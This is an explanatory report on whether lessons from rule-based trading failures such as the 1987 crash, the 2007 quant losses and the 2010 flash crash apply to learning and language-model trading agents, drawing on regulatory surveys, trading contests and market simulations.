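# How far lessons from rule-based trading algorithms carry to learning and language-model agents

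## What were rule-based trading algorithms, and how did they fail?

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to decide what to buy or sell in a financial market and to send and manage the orders. Such programs generate more than half of the trading volume in American shares, according to *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024). For most of the history of algorithmic trading, people wrote the rules that the programs followed. Three episodes did much to shape how regulators and trading firms view machines in markets: the stock market crash of October 1987, the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007, and the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010.

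Two newer kinds of program have since begun to trade. One works out its own strategies by trial and error. The other passes market data and news to a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and trades on its output. Whether the lessons of the older failures apply to these programs depends on what happened in those failures, which takes some market vocabulary to explain.

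### Orders, prices and liquidity

People and programs trade on an exchange by sending orders. A limit order sets a price, for example "buy 200 shares at $99.90 or less", and waits in a list called the order book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at the best price in the book.

Suppose a company's future income makes each of its shares worth about $100. This is the share's fundamental value. Nobody knows it exactly, and the latest trade price can be far from it. Suppose also that the order book holds offers to buy 200 shares at $99.90, 300 at $99.80, 500 at $99.50 and 1,000 at $99.00. A person who sells 100 shares with a market order gets $99.90 for each. A person who sells 1,000 shares instead uses up the top three offers, gets an average of $99.67 per share, and leaves the latest price at $99.50. The 40-cent drop from $99.90 is the order's price impact, and it happens even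 though nothing about the company has changed.

Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. It depends on orders that other people can cancel. If every buyer in the example halves the number of shares they offer to buy before the large sale arrives, selling the same 1,000 shares pushes the price down to $99.00, a drop of 90 cents. Many of the waiting orders in a modern market come from intermediaries, firms that buy from whoever wants to sell and resell soon afterwards for a small gain. They don't want to own the shares for long, so they keep their holdings small.

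### Three kinds of trader

A rule-based trading algorithm is a program whose decisions follow instructions written by people, such as "sell 9% of each minute's volume". Its author may not foresee what the instructions will do in an unusual market, but anyone with the instructions and the market data can work out the next order.

A learning agent finds its own strategy by trying actions and keeping those that earned the most. Its makers choose the goal and the training data but don't specify its actions. An agent that has to sell 10,000 shares a day at the best average price might learn to sell heavily in the last hour, even though nobody programmed that rule.

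A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads market data and text and decides what to trade. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes the version that private investors use. A client asks a question in an app, and within seconds the agent reads the market news, produces a forecast, proposes a mix of investments, runs a risk check and carries out the trades. The agent runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one provider makes and many different products use.

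All three of the failures below involved rule-based trading.

### October 1987: a formula that sold as prices fell

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses. Pension funds and other institutions wanted to gain when shares rose without losing much when they fell. Vendors offered them computer models that calculated how much of a portfolio to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. When the market fell, the calculated proportion of shares fell too, and the client sold shares.

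After the crash, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, to investigate. It reported that institutions held between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under such formulas, and that a typical formula called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. This plan was reasonable for a single fund, which could count on others to buy, but across all the funds a 10% fall called for more than $12 billion of sales, even at the lower estimate. The formulas had also increased the funds' exposure, because pension funds that adopted them typically put more money into shares, believing they could sell quickly.

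The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion worse than the markets expected, and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices dropped, and the insurers sold as their formulas required. They mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole stock index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. They sold the equivalent of $530 million of stock on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

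Selling in the Chicago futures market spread to the New York share market through index arbitrage. Whenever futures became cheaper than the underlying shares, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares. That pushed share prices down, which triggered more portfolio insurance selling.

By Friday's close the market was already down 10%. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders understood the formulas and could see that more sales were due, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price. On Monday 19 October the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers' trades, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. In the afternoon the New York exchange's order system fell behind, and arbitrageurs who no longer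 trusted it stopped trading. Without them buying futures, the futures price dropped far below the share price, which deterred people from buying shares. The Dow Jones index of leading American companies fell 508 points that day, or 22.6%.

The task force treated the formulas as amplifying a fall that had other causes, and its own figures support this view. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Among large institutions, mutual funds sold more shares in New York that day ($2.2 billion) than portfolio insurers did ($1.7 billion), largely because their customers wanted their money back. Those funds followed no formula, but the task force remarked that their selling looked much like the insurers' selling to the market. The Dow regained only 102 of the 508 lost points on Tuesday, which suggests that much of the fall reflected a lasting change in what investors thought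 shares were worth.

Events on Tuesday came close to an experiment, though. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which kept most of the insurers from selling. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Rumours and company announcements were also moving prices, so the comparison isn't clean, but prices moved in the direction the task force's account would predict.

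The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms called the underlying mistake an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had judged the market deep enough to absorb its own sales, which was true as long as the others weren't selling too.

### August 2007: similar holdings, sold together

Quantitative hedge funds choose shares by statistical ranking. A typical fund of the kind that suffered in 2007 buys shares that rank well on measures such as a company's book value relative to its price. It sells short those that rank badly, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The two sides are about equal in size, so the effects of a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancel out. On paper, this protects the fund well against a crash like that of 1987.

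In the week of 6 August 2007 many of these funds suffered unprecedented losses, while the market as a whole had no comparable disaster. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed the "unwind" hypothesis that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. To close a long/short portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it sold short, which lowers the prices of well-ranked shares and raises the prices of badly ranked ones. Any other fund with a similar ranking then loses on both sides. If the loss is large enough, that fund also cuts its positions, causing further losses at similar funds.

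Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, then the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price moves followed a bell curve, one that large would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe, so the sensible conclusion is that they did not follow one. Past prices contained little information about what would happen when many holders of the same portfolio exited at the same time.

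Khandani and Lo (2011) later traced the timing in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* by simulating standard strategies on historical transactions. They identified a small unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1 p.m. They estimated that such portfolios were sold down from July until the end of the year. They also simulated a simple intermediary that bought shares after they fell and sold them after they rose. It made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. They inferred from this that real intermediaries began pulling out their capital on 8 August.

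This evidence is indirect. It reconstructs what funds probably held from the behaviour of simulated portfolios, and it does not identify the fund that sold first. The mechanism is plausible and the timing fits, but the explanation relies on inference, whereas the 1987 account draws on records of actual trades. People may well have decided to make the first sale, but the episode was dangerous because so many funds' methods had led them to hold similar shares.

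### 6 May 2010: a program paced by volume

A flash crash is a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one took place on 6 May 2010 in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in a joint report later that year. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on each side, to track who held what from minute to minute. Together, the two studies give the following sequence, in New York time.

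1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day with few waiting orders, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares that it owned. The program's target was 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.
2. High-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade many times a second), other intermediaries and longer-term buyers took the contracts at first. So did arbitrageurs, who bought futures and sold shares, and thereby carried the pressure into the share market as in 1987.
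3. The intermediaries soon had all they were willing to hold. High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never more than 1,500.
4. Programs with full inventories sold to one another, which regulators likened to passing a hot potato. This raised the volume without adding any lasting buyer. For a program that sells 9% of volume, more volume means faster selling: if 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute it sends 1,800, and if 40,000 do it sends 3,600.
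5. Shortly before 2:45 the high-frequency traders sold off about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the book, under 1% of the morning's level. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts.
6. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. It was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08.

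Individual shares still traded at extreme prices after the E-mini recovered. Many private investors had left their brokers stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. These orders reached markets with hardly any buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices.

Researchers largely agree on the sequence of events but still disagree about the cause. The joint report put the sell program at the start of the chain. The day after its release, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the report showed there was "no one culprit". Markets were on edge over bad news from Europe, he said, and liquidity was already drying up. Euromoney's *Securities trading* column reported that some in the trade were unpersuaded by the regulators' account. Nanex, a market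 data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade at once against waiting buyers. If that is right, the program is unlikely to have driven the price down by itself. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which contradicts Nanex's claim. They suspected instead that the arbitrage link between the futures and a fund tracking the same index had broken down. Another group found that trading was already unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

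The other open question is what role high-frequency traders played. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the link between these traders' inventories and prices while the market fell, though the slower market makers' behaviour did change. The high-frequency traders' programs apparently kept trading as they did on other days, which included buying just before prices rose and selling just before they fell. But the data cover only completed trades, so we can't tell from them whether these traders cancelled buy orders that would have cushioned the fall.

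Gao and colleagues built an artificial E-mini market, added a seller that copied the 2010 program, and varied the conditions. The crash was shallower when traders who cared about fundamental value came to the market more often. Raising the program's share of volume did not steadily deepen the crash, and changing the intermediaries' inventory limits had no steady effect in either direction. Because the simulated crash starts with the big seller, the model can't settle whether the real one would have happened without that seller. The results do suggest that the severity of the crash depended heavily on how quickly ordinary buyers arrived.

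### Speed cascades and crowding

Two dynamics recur in these cases, and both can be stated without reference to how a trader reaches its decisions.

A speed cascade is a chain in which automated orders move the price and the move triggers further automated orders before slower traders can step in. Suppose that a 1% fall triggers automated sales of *S* dollars, and that each dollar of sales lowers the price by a further *k* percent. Then every 1% fall causes another fall of *g* = *S* × *k* percent, and an initial fall of *d* percent grows to

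*d* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *d* / (1 − *g*), as long as *g* is below 1.

At *g* = 0.5 the market falls twice as far as the original news would have taken it, and at 0.9 ten times as far. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until the programs have nothing left to sell, somebody halts trading, or new buyers come in. For portfolio insurance, $60 billion under formulas that sold 20% after a 10% fall gives an *S* of roughly $1.2 billion. The quantity *k* is harder to estimate because it rises as buyers leave. A market can therefore start with a harmless *g* that later becomes ruinous, which probably best describes the minutes before 2:45 p.m. in the 2010 flash crash. The big program in that crash responded to volume, so the trigger needn't be the price.

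Testing for a cascade among any group of traders requires measuring how their orders respond to a fall in price, how far those orders move the price, and how long one round of the loop takes compared with how long other buyers take to arrive. Traders that buy when prices fall have a negative *S*, so the same calculation gives a smaller fall.

Crowding means that many traders hold similar positions or follow similar rules, so that they try to sell at the same time. Suppose 100 traders each have daily net orders that vary by a typical amount of $1 million. If they decide independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the group's typical net order is $10 million. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, it is about $71 million. In general, for *N* traders with typical order *σ* and correlation *ρ*, it is *σ* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*). The danger depends on how this total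 compares with what the market can absorb, and on the correlation in a falling market, which may be a good deal higher than in a calm one.

A crowd of traders can do damage slowly, as the funds did over months in 2007, and a cascade can start from a single large seller, as regulators believe happened in 2010. The 1987 crash involved both a crowd and a cascade. None of these events required a program to malfunction, unlike in 2012, when faulty software nearly destroyed the broker Knight Capital. The insurance models calculated the ratios their clients had paid for, and the 2010 program kept to its 9% target, so checking each program against its instructions would have found nothing wrong. A test for crowding has to compare traders' rules as well as their holdings. The pension funds of 1987 could own quite different shares and still be part of the same crowd, because they had bought the same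 kind of formula.

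## How do today's trading agents differ from the older algorithms?

Lessons from old trading failures carry over only as far as the old programs resemble the new ones, so the usual contrast between them needs checking. Accounts of AI in finance often describe new programs as adapting as they go, and older ones as written by hand, tested and then left alone. The programs of 1987 and 2010 fit that description of older programs fairly well. The funds of 2007 fit it less well, because they made many of their choices statistically. Trading firms were also using data to set parts of their programs years before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account, and one notorious failure came from a hand-written program that nobody had retested.

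### How fixed, and how hand-written?

The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where several large proprietary trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) are based. In 2022 the Dutch regulator, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), sent questionnaires to some of these firms and interviewed their specialists about how their programs worked. Its news release, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, puts the number of firms at four. The full study, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, found that 80% to 100% of their programs for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component, meaning a part that adjusts itself to data.

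Nearly all of these components predicted a price a very short time ahead. The firms trained them by supervised learning, which adjusts the weight on each input until the model's answers come close to the right answers for many past examples. Some of the models were simple regressions and others were neural networks, and they tended to have hundreds or even thousands of inputs. Typical inputs were the number of waiting orders, the balance between buyers and sellers, and the recent price trend, each measured over many intervals. None of the models used a company's fundamental value.

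The AFM illustrates the change with a program that buys a share whenever it expects the price to be higher one second later. In the old version, experienced traders agree that a price will probably keep rising if it has risen more than 1% in ten seconds, and they write that threshold into the program. In the newer version, a statistical model with 1,000 inputs makes the forecast. The line of code that sends the order is the same in both. The regulator also noticed that a firm using the newer version may well answer "no" when asked whether it uses machine learning to trade, because the machine-learning part only makes forecasts. That may be one reason people still think of trading algorithms as hand-written.

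The firms also updated these models' weights regularly, which could change how a program behaved. For example, a model might forecast the next price change by multiplying the change over the past ten seconds by a weight. With a weight of 0.3, the model responds to a rise of 2 cents by forecasting a further rise of 0.6 cents, and the program buys. Later the firm refits the model to recent data, in which rises have tended to reverse, and the weight becomes −0.1. The model now responds to the same 2-cent rise by forecasting a fall of 0.2 cents, so the program doesn't buy. The trading code is unchanged, but any test the firm ran before the refit tested different behaviour.

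The AFM looked at only four firms and warned that its findings do not represent high-frequency trading in general, but other evidence is consistent with them. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, said in *AI in Trading* (2026) that finance has long been a pioneer in statistical and machine learning, and that more advanced AI in markets is still "relatively nascent". In a Dutch survey of 323 institutions, *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), the AFM found that proprietary traders still use AI to forecast prices and tune their strategies.

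Learning agents differ from older trading algorithms in how the rule for choosing an action is set. In the programs that the AFM examined, people had written both the list of possible actions and the rule that linked a forecast to an action. A program could send, change or cancel an order when the forecast crossed a set threshold. The regulator found no firm using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, although most of the firms thought that it might become useful. Its example of such an agent is an intermediary's program that can place a buy order at any of 100 price levels. The program learns in training that the fifth-best level has earned the most in a given state of the order book, so it bids there. The programmer supplied the 100 options but did not know which one the program would pick.

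By 2026 the AFM had added self-learning algorithms to its list of risks in *AI in Capital Markets*, but its accompanying statement described the report as an outline of a possible future. In the older programs, the rules for acting were mostly written by hand, but the rules for predicting often were not.

### How well tested? Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital Americas used a router called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the market until the full order was filled. The router did not make forecasts or learn.

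When Knight changed its router's code, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no colleague checked, according to Feldman's case summary in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server had a feature that counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight had earlier moved this feature and had never retested the code to see whether the feature still worked.

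One of Knight Capital's servers kept trading on orders that it had already completed. According to the SEC's order, Knight was processing 212 small orders from retail customers when its router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 for each customer order. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million on shares that it had never meant to trade.

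The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the controls it did have. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. It was the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the exchanges.

Unlike the programs of 1987 and 2010, Knight's router did something nobody at the firm wanted, although people had written every line of it. Knight's staff were wrong about which program was running on one server. We can't tell from one firm how often others skipped their tests, but the case shows that a program with fixed rules may still be untested. Because the code was readable, investigators could later trace the losses to a particular server and a missing check.

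### Four points of comparison

The table compares the three kinds of trader in their pure forms. The Dutch firms' programs fall between the first two columns because people specified their actions, but their forecasts came from training.

| | Rule-based algorithm | Learning agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the strategy? | A firm's staff or a vendor, as exact instructions | Training finds it; people set the goal and the possible actions | The user's request, the developer's instructions and the model's training each supply a part |
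| Does it change in use? | Only when somebody edits or refits it | Continuously if it keeps learning, otherwise at each retraining | When the provider updates the model, or when the instructions or stored notes change |
| Can people read it? | Yes, apart from any fitted weights | Its actions, but hardly its reasons | Its instructions and its written reasons, but not the calculation that produced them |
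| How many firms share it? | One, or many if a vendor sells it | Usually one | Potentially every customer of the same foundation model |

Today's trading agents differ less sharply from the older algorithms than the usual contrast suggests. A firm can stop a learning agent from learning once training is over, which leaves it as fixed as the 9% rule, though much harder to read. A language-model agent's instructions are in plain English, so most people can read them more easily than a trading firm's code, but nobody can work out the next order from them. "Sell 9% of each minute's volume" has one meaning, while "buy solid companies when they look cheap" leaves the model to decide which companies are solid and when they are cheap. Most language models also pick their words with some randomness, so the same instruction and the same news can lead to different orders on two attempts.

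Investors also shared strategies in the past, as the history of portfolio insurance shows, but with language models the shared part is larger and comes from an outside supplier. Robinhood, an American broker popular with private investors, lets customers choose among models from several AI companies for their trading agents. When it announced the service, Robinhood (2026) offered one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-Luna, free until the end of the year, which gives thousands of people with different aims a reason to pick the same model.

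Suppliers also know things about their systems that their customers don't. In a survey of British financial firms, only 24% said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they got from other companies, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Knight could inspect its own router, but a firm that rents a foundation model can't inspect the weights, and the provider may change them.

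### Inside a language-model trading agent

A foundation model on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into a trader, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software that gathers data, sends the data to the model along with instructions, and converts the reply into an order. Many designs copy the division of labour in an investment firm and run the model several times in different roles. A typical sequence for one share, in an account of $10,000, goes like this:

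1. **Analysts.** One copy of the model receives the company's accounts, another the recent news, another the price history. Each writes a short report, for example that profits rose but the share has already gained 8% this month.
2. **Researchers.** One copy argues from these reports that the account should buy the share, and another argues against. They may go back and forth for several rounds.
3. **Manager.** A further copy reads the debate, looks at what the account already holds, and decides how much to risk. It might settle on $1,000, if the user's limit for any single share is 10% of the account.
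4. **Trader.** The last copy turns the decision into an order, such as "buy 10 shares at $99.90 or less".

Ordinary code then checks the order against the user's limits and passes it to the broker. The investment-app agents that Kohli describes go through a similar sequence within seconds. Simpler agents handle every step in a single role.

The debate between the researchers is a weaker safeguard than a debate between two people, because both researchers usually run on the same model. If that model learned something false from its training data about, say, how shares react to interest rates, the analysts, researchers and manager are all likely to share the mistake. These agents also need seconds or minutes to react, because they read and write in several stages, whereas a high-frequency program can react in a small fraction of a second. This difference in speed matters for flash crashes.

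Connecting an agent to a broker has become easy. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers link their own agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets an authorised agent use outside data and services. In September it announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its app. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it, chooses a model and describes a strategy in a chat. The agent can spend only the money in that account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they turn approval off.

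Robinhood also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent will carry out repeatedly, at any hour, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. A customer who tells an agent to sell a share after a 5% fall has more or less recreated the stop-loss order, which did heavy damage to individual shares in May 2010. Some of the new agents' behaviour will therefore come from fixed rules like those in older algorithms, written by people who may not think they are writing trading programs.

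### Use by financial firms

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among those 105:

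- 80% used agents to support decisions that people made;
- 46% had agents that could act within preset rules;
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions;
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The last figure amounts to about two firms. Most of the agents had nothing to do with trading, and the most common kinds helped with office work and computer programming. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for any one of the sensitive tasks in the survey, such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting plans for the following year. The trade journalist Jakubowski (2026) drew the same conclusion from the survey in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The 86% in that headline covers all kinds of AI, much of it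 unrelated to agents.

The survey relied on firms' own reports, and those that answered the full version may be unusually interested in AI. If so, the share of all British firms with agents is lower than 80%. The low figure for autonomous trading is more reliable, because the firms most interested in AI would be the most likely to have tried it. Among firms that answered the full survey, 94% had general policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

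The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged in November that firms still make limited use of agents in functions the system depends on, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee was already worried that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of money and leave less time to react, even if each agent did what its owner intended. The 1987 crash involved the same mechanism with a different kind of trader.

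Large firms elsewhere seem just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November that 凤凰网 summarised. A week later, professional traders told Risk.net that agentic trading was "a long way off", citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of relationships between people (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). These traders have an obvious interest in saying so, but the survey supports their view for now.

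### Use by private investors

Private investors have gone further, with less money. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026. By 29 September there were over 150,000, or about one for every 185 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. The company also counted almost 30 million uses of its tools by agents each day, about 200 per account. Most of these are presumably requests for prices and other data.

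Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the company's October earnings call that agentic accounts held more than $250 million (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). The whole platform held nearly $400 billion, so agents controlled around 0.06% of customers' assets. The average agentic account held less than about $1,700, or somewhat more if the agentic total was well above $250 million.

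If all these agents held only shares and sold everything on the same day, they would sell about $250 million, which is small next to the sales that moved markets in the past. Portfolio insurers sold more than twice as much on Wednesday 14 October 1987, before the crash itself began and in a much smaller market. Other brokers add to the total. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* names Webull, Public.com and eToro as offering related services, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched its own version in June. Selling by many agents at once could still matter for a thinly traded share or cryptocurrency, where a few million dollars can move the price a long way.

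### Contests with real money

Live contests offer a view of agents that trade with no human help. The research firm Nof1 ran the first season of its Alpha Arena contest for 17 days from 18 October 2025, and gave each of six models $10,000 to trade in live markets. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported the closing balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
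|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* put GPT-5's loss a little higher, at more than 62%.

Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an account run without any skill typically swings by 5% a day, which is plausible for aggressive bets on cryptocurrency. Over 17 days, its typical swing would be about 5% × √17, or 21%. The best of six such accounts would on average gain about 26%, slightly more than Qwen did.

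The losses are harder to attribute to luck. Together the six accounts lost 30% of their money. If the models had bet independently, chance would typically have moved their average result by only about 8%. Either most of the models traded badly, or several of them made similar bets and lost together. The closing balances don't show which happened, but the second explanation would worry a regulator.

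*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a second contest, in which the University of Hong Kong's business school gave agents built on models from ten AI developers access to the live currency market. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had been one of only two models to make money in Alpha Arena. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reported that neither trading more often nor taking more risk reliably brought higher returns. The models that did best on the school's earlier reasoning tests did not necessarily trade best, so a firm can't choose a trading agent from general rankings. All of the Alpha Arena models have since had successors, and one season with the 2025 versions is weak evidence of how well today's agents trade.

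### The missing number

None of these figures gives the share of trading volume that comes from language-model agents, which is the number that matters most for a crash. The British survey counts firms, Robinhood counts accounts and dollars, and a contest measures profit, so volume can't be worked out from any of them. For example, a $1,700 account that turns over its holdings ten times a day trades as much as a $17,000 account that does so once. Estimates do exist for algorithms in general, such as the AFM's (2023) figure of 74% of transactions on Dutch markets.

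Counting agents' trades would be difficult even with full access to the exchanges' records, because it isn't obvious which trades belong to an agent. A Robinhood customer who approves an agent's proposal has placed the trade, but if the customer approves every proposal without much thought, the agent has in effect made the decision. The same problem applies to the 80% of British firms whose agents support human decisions. The survey's figures would be the same whether those agents had a substantial influence on prices or almost none.

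This leaves *S*, the sales that a 1% fall sets off in the cascade calculation, unknown for language-model agents. It is probably very small today because the sums involved are small. But it could grow quickly, and regulators would have little warning without a count of agents' trades.

### Project Logos: a comparison in an artificial market

Central banks have begun to study how such agents would behave if they did manage a lot of money. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers are building an artificial market in which simulated asset managers divide their money among investments. Some managers follow simple written rules, and others are language-model agents. The researchers observe how both kinds interpret information, allocate capital and respond to limits over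 time under the same controlled conditions.

This design lets researchers swap rule-based managers for language-model managers in an artificial market and keep everything else the same. The historical record can't isolate the trading method in this way, because in 1987 and 2007 it acted together with the size of the positions and the news, and investigators have argued ever since about how much each contributed. The topics on the project's poster include what causes correlated behaviour, how far agents amplify a shock under stress, and whether some intervention could change what they do. For the cascade formula, such experiments could estimate how strongly language-model managers sell after a fall, and whether that response is larger or smaller than under a written rule.

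The bank listed Project Logos as ongoing, with no results reported, when it last updated the project's page on 4 June 2026. Business Quarter still described it as under way in late November. Its findings will apply most directly to slow portfolio decisions, which are closer to the crowded selling of 2007 than to the minutes before 2:45 p.m. in the flash crash. They will also depend on how the artificial market turns orders into prices, since a market with too many patient buyers will absorb almost any mistake the agents make.

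## Can agents that take minutes to decide still cause a flash crash?

In the last minutes of the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency programs passed contracts to one another many times a second, and five seconds without trading were enough to steady the price. A language-model agent that needs several minutes for each decision can't trade at that speed, which at least keeps it out of the fastest crashes. Gao and colleagues cite a count of more than 18,000 "mini flash crashes" in American shares between 2006 and 2011, abrupt price changes so brief that an agent taking four minutes to decide would miss them altogether.

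Larger price falls last long enough for slow agents to join in. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models trade, then simulated a market of agents with the same trading habits. A few hundred agents were enough to crash it, although each took four minutes to act.

### How long a decision takes

*TradingAgents* (2024) is the most widely used academic version of the multi-role agent. Wang and Saxena ran its public code five times in the fastest configuration, with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning. The median run took over 240 seconds, and users who choose a stronger model will probably wait longer.

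Other designs work at a similar pace. The agents in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) took 7 to 13 minutes and cost roughly $5 to $8 per scenario when they debated at length. The test framework *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) calls its agent once every five minutes. In the Alpha Arena contest, the models made decisions minutes to a few hours apart, according to Nof1's own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. By comparison, Wang and Saxena put the typical reaction time at under a ten-thousandth of a second for high-frequency trading and about 10 seconds for daily trading.

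Owners of share-trading agents may have little reason to speed them up. When *LiveTradeBench* (2025) made agents update their decisions less often, returns fell by about 2% on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. In share trading, a short delay barely changed returns, which rose slightly.

Tests on past prices can't show whether slow agents cause crashes, because the agent's own orders don't change those prices. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) lists market impact among the field's main bottlenecks. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems at the core of the survey included explicit transaction costs. Wang and Saxena's experiment is useful because the agents' orders move the price that other agents then read.

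### How three models traded

Wang and Saxena tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market snapshots, each describing an account that held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. The snapshot included the last five minutes of prices, the purchase price, and the account's profit or loss so far. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold, and the number of shares.

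The 108 snapshots covered every combination of nine recent price changes (from −6% to +6%), two positions (just bought, or already losing 3%), three companies, and whether there was a headline. The headline was an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. Each model answered every snapshot three times because its answers vary, so pooling the three companies gives nine answers for each market state.

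| Model | Sold after the headline | Behaviour without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Bought after falls in up to 67% of cases if it had just bought; sold in up to 33% if the position was losing |

When the models sold after the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The last column is relevant to *S*, the sales that a 1% price fall triggers in the cascade calculation. *S* is zero for Luna, positive for DeepSeek once the position has lost money, and can be positive or negative for Gemini.

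The selling didn't depend on the exact wording. Wang and Saxena replaced the SEC story with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation. They also tried instructions modelled on multi-role designs, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager urging the trader to protect capital. Across these versions, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. This supports using a single prompt in place of a team of agents, since the trader at the end of the chain responds to the news in much the same way.

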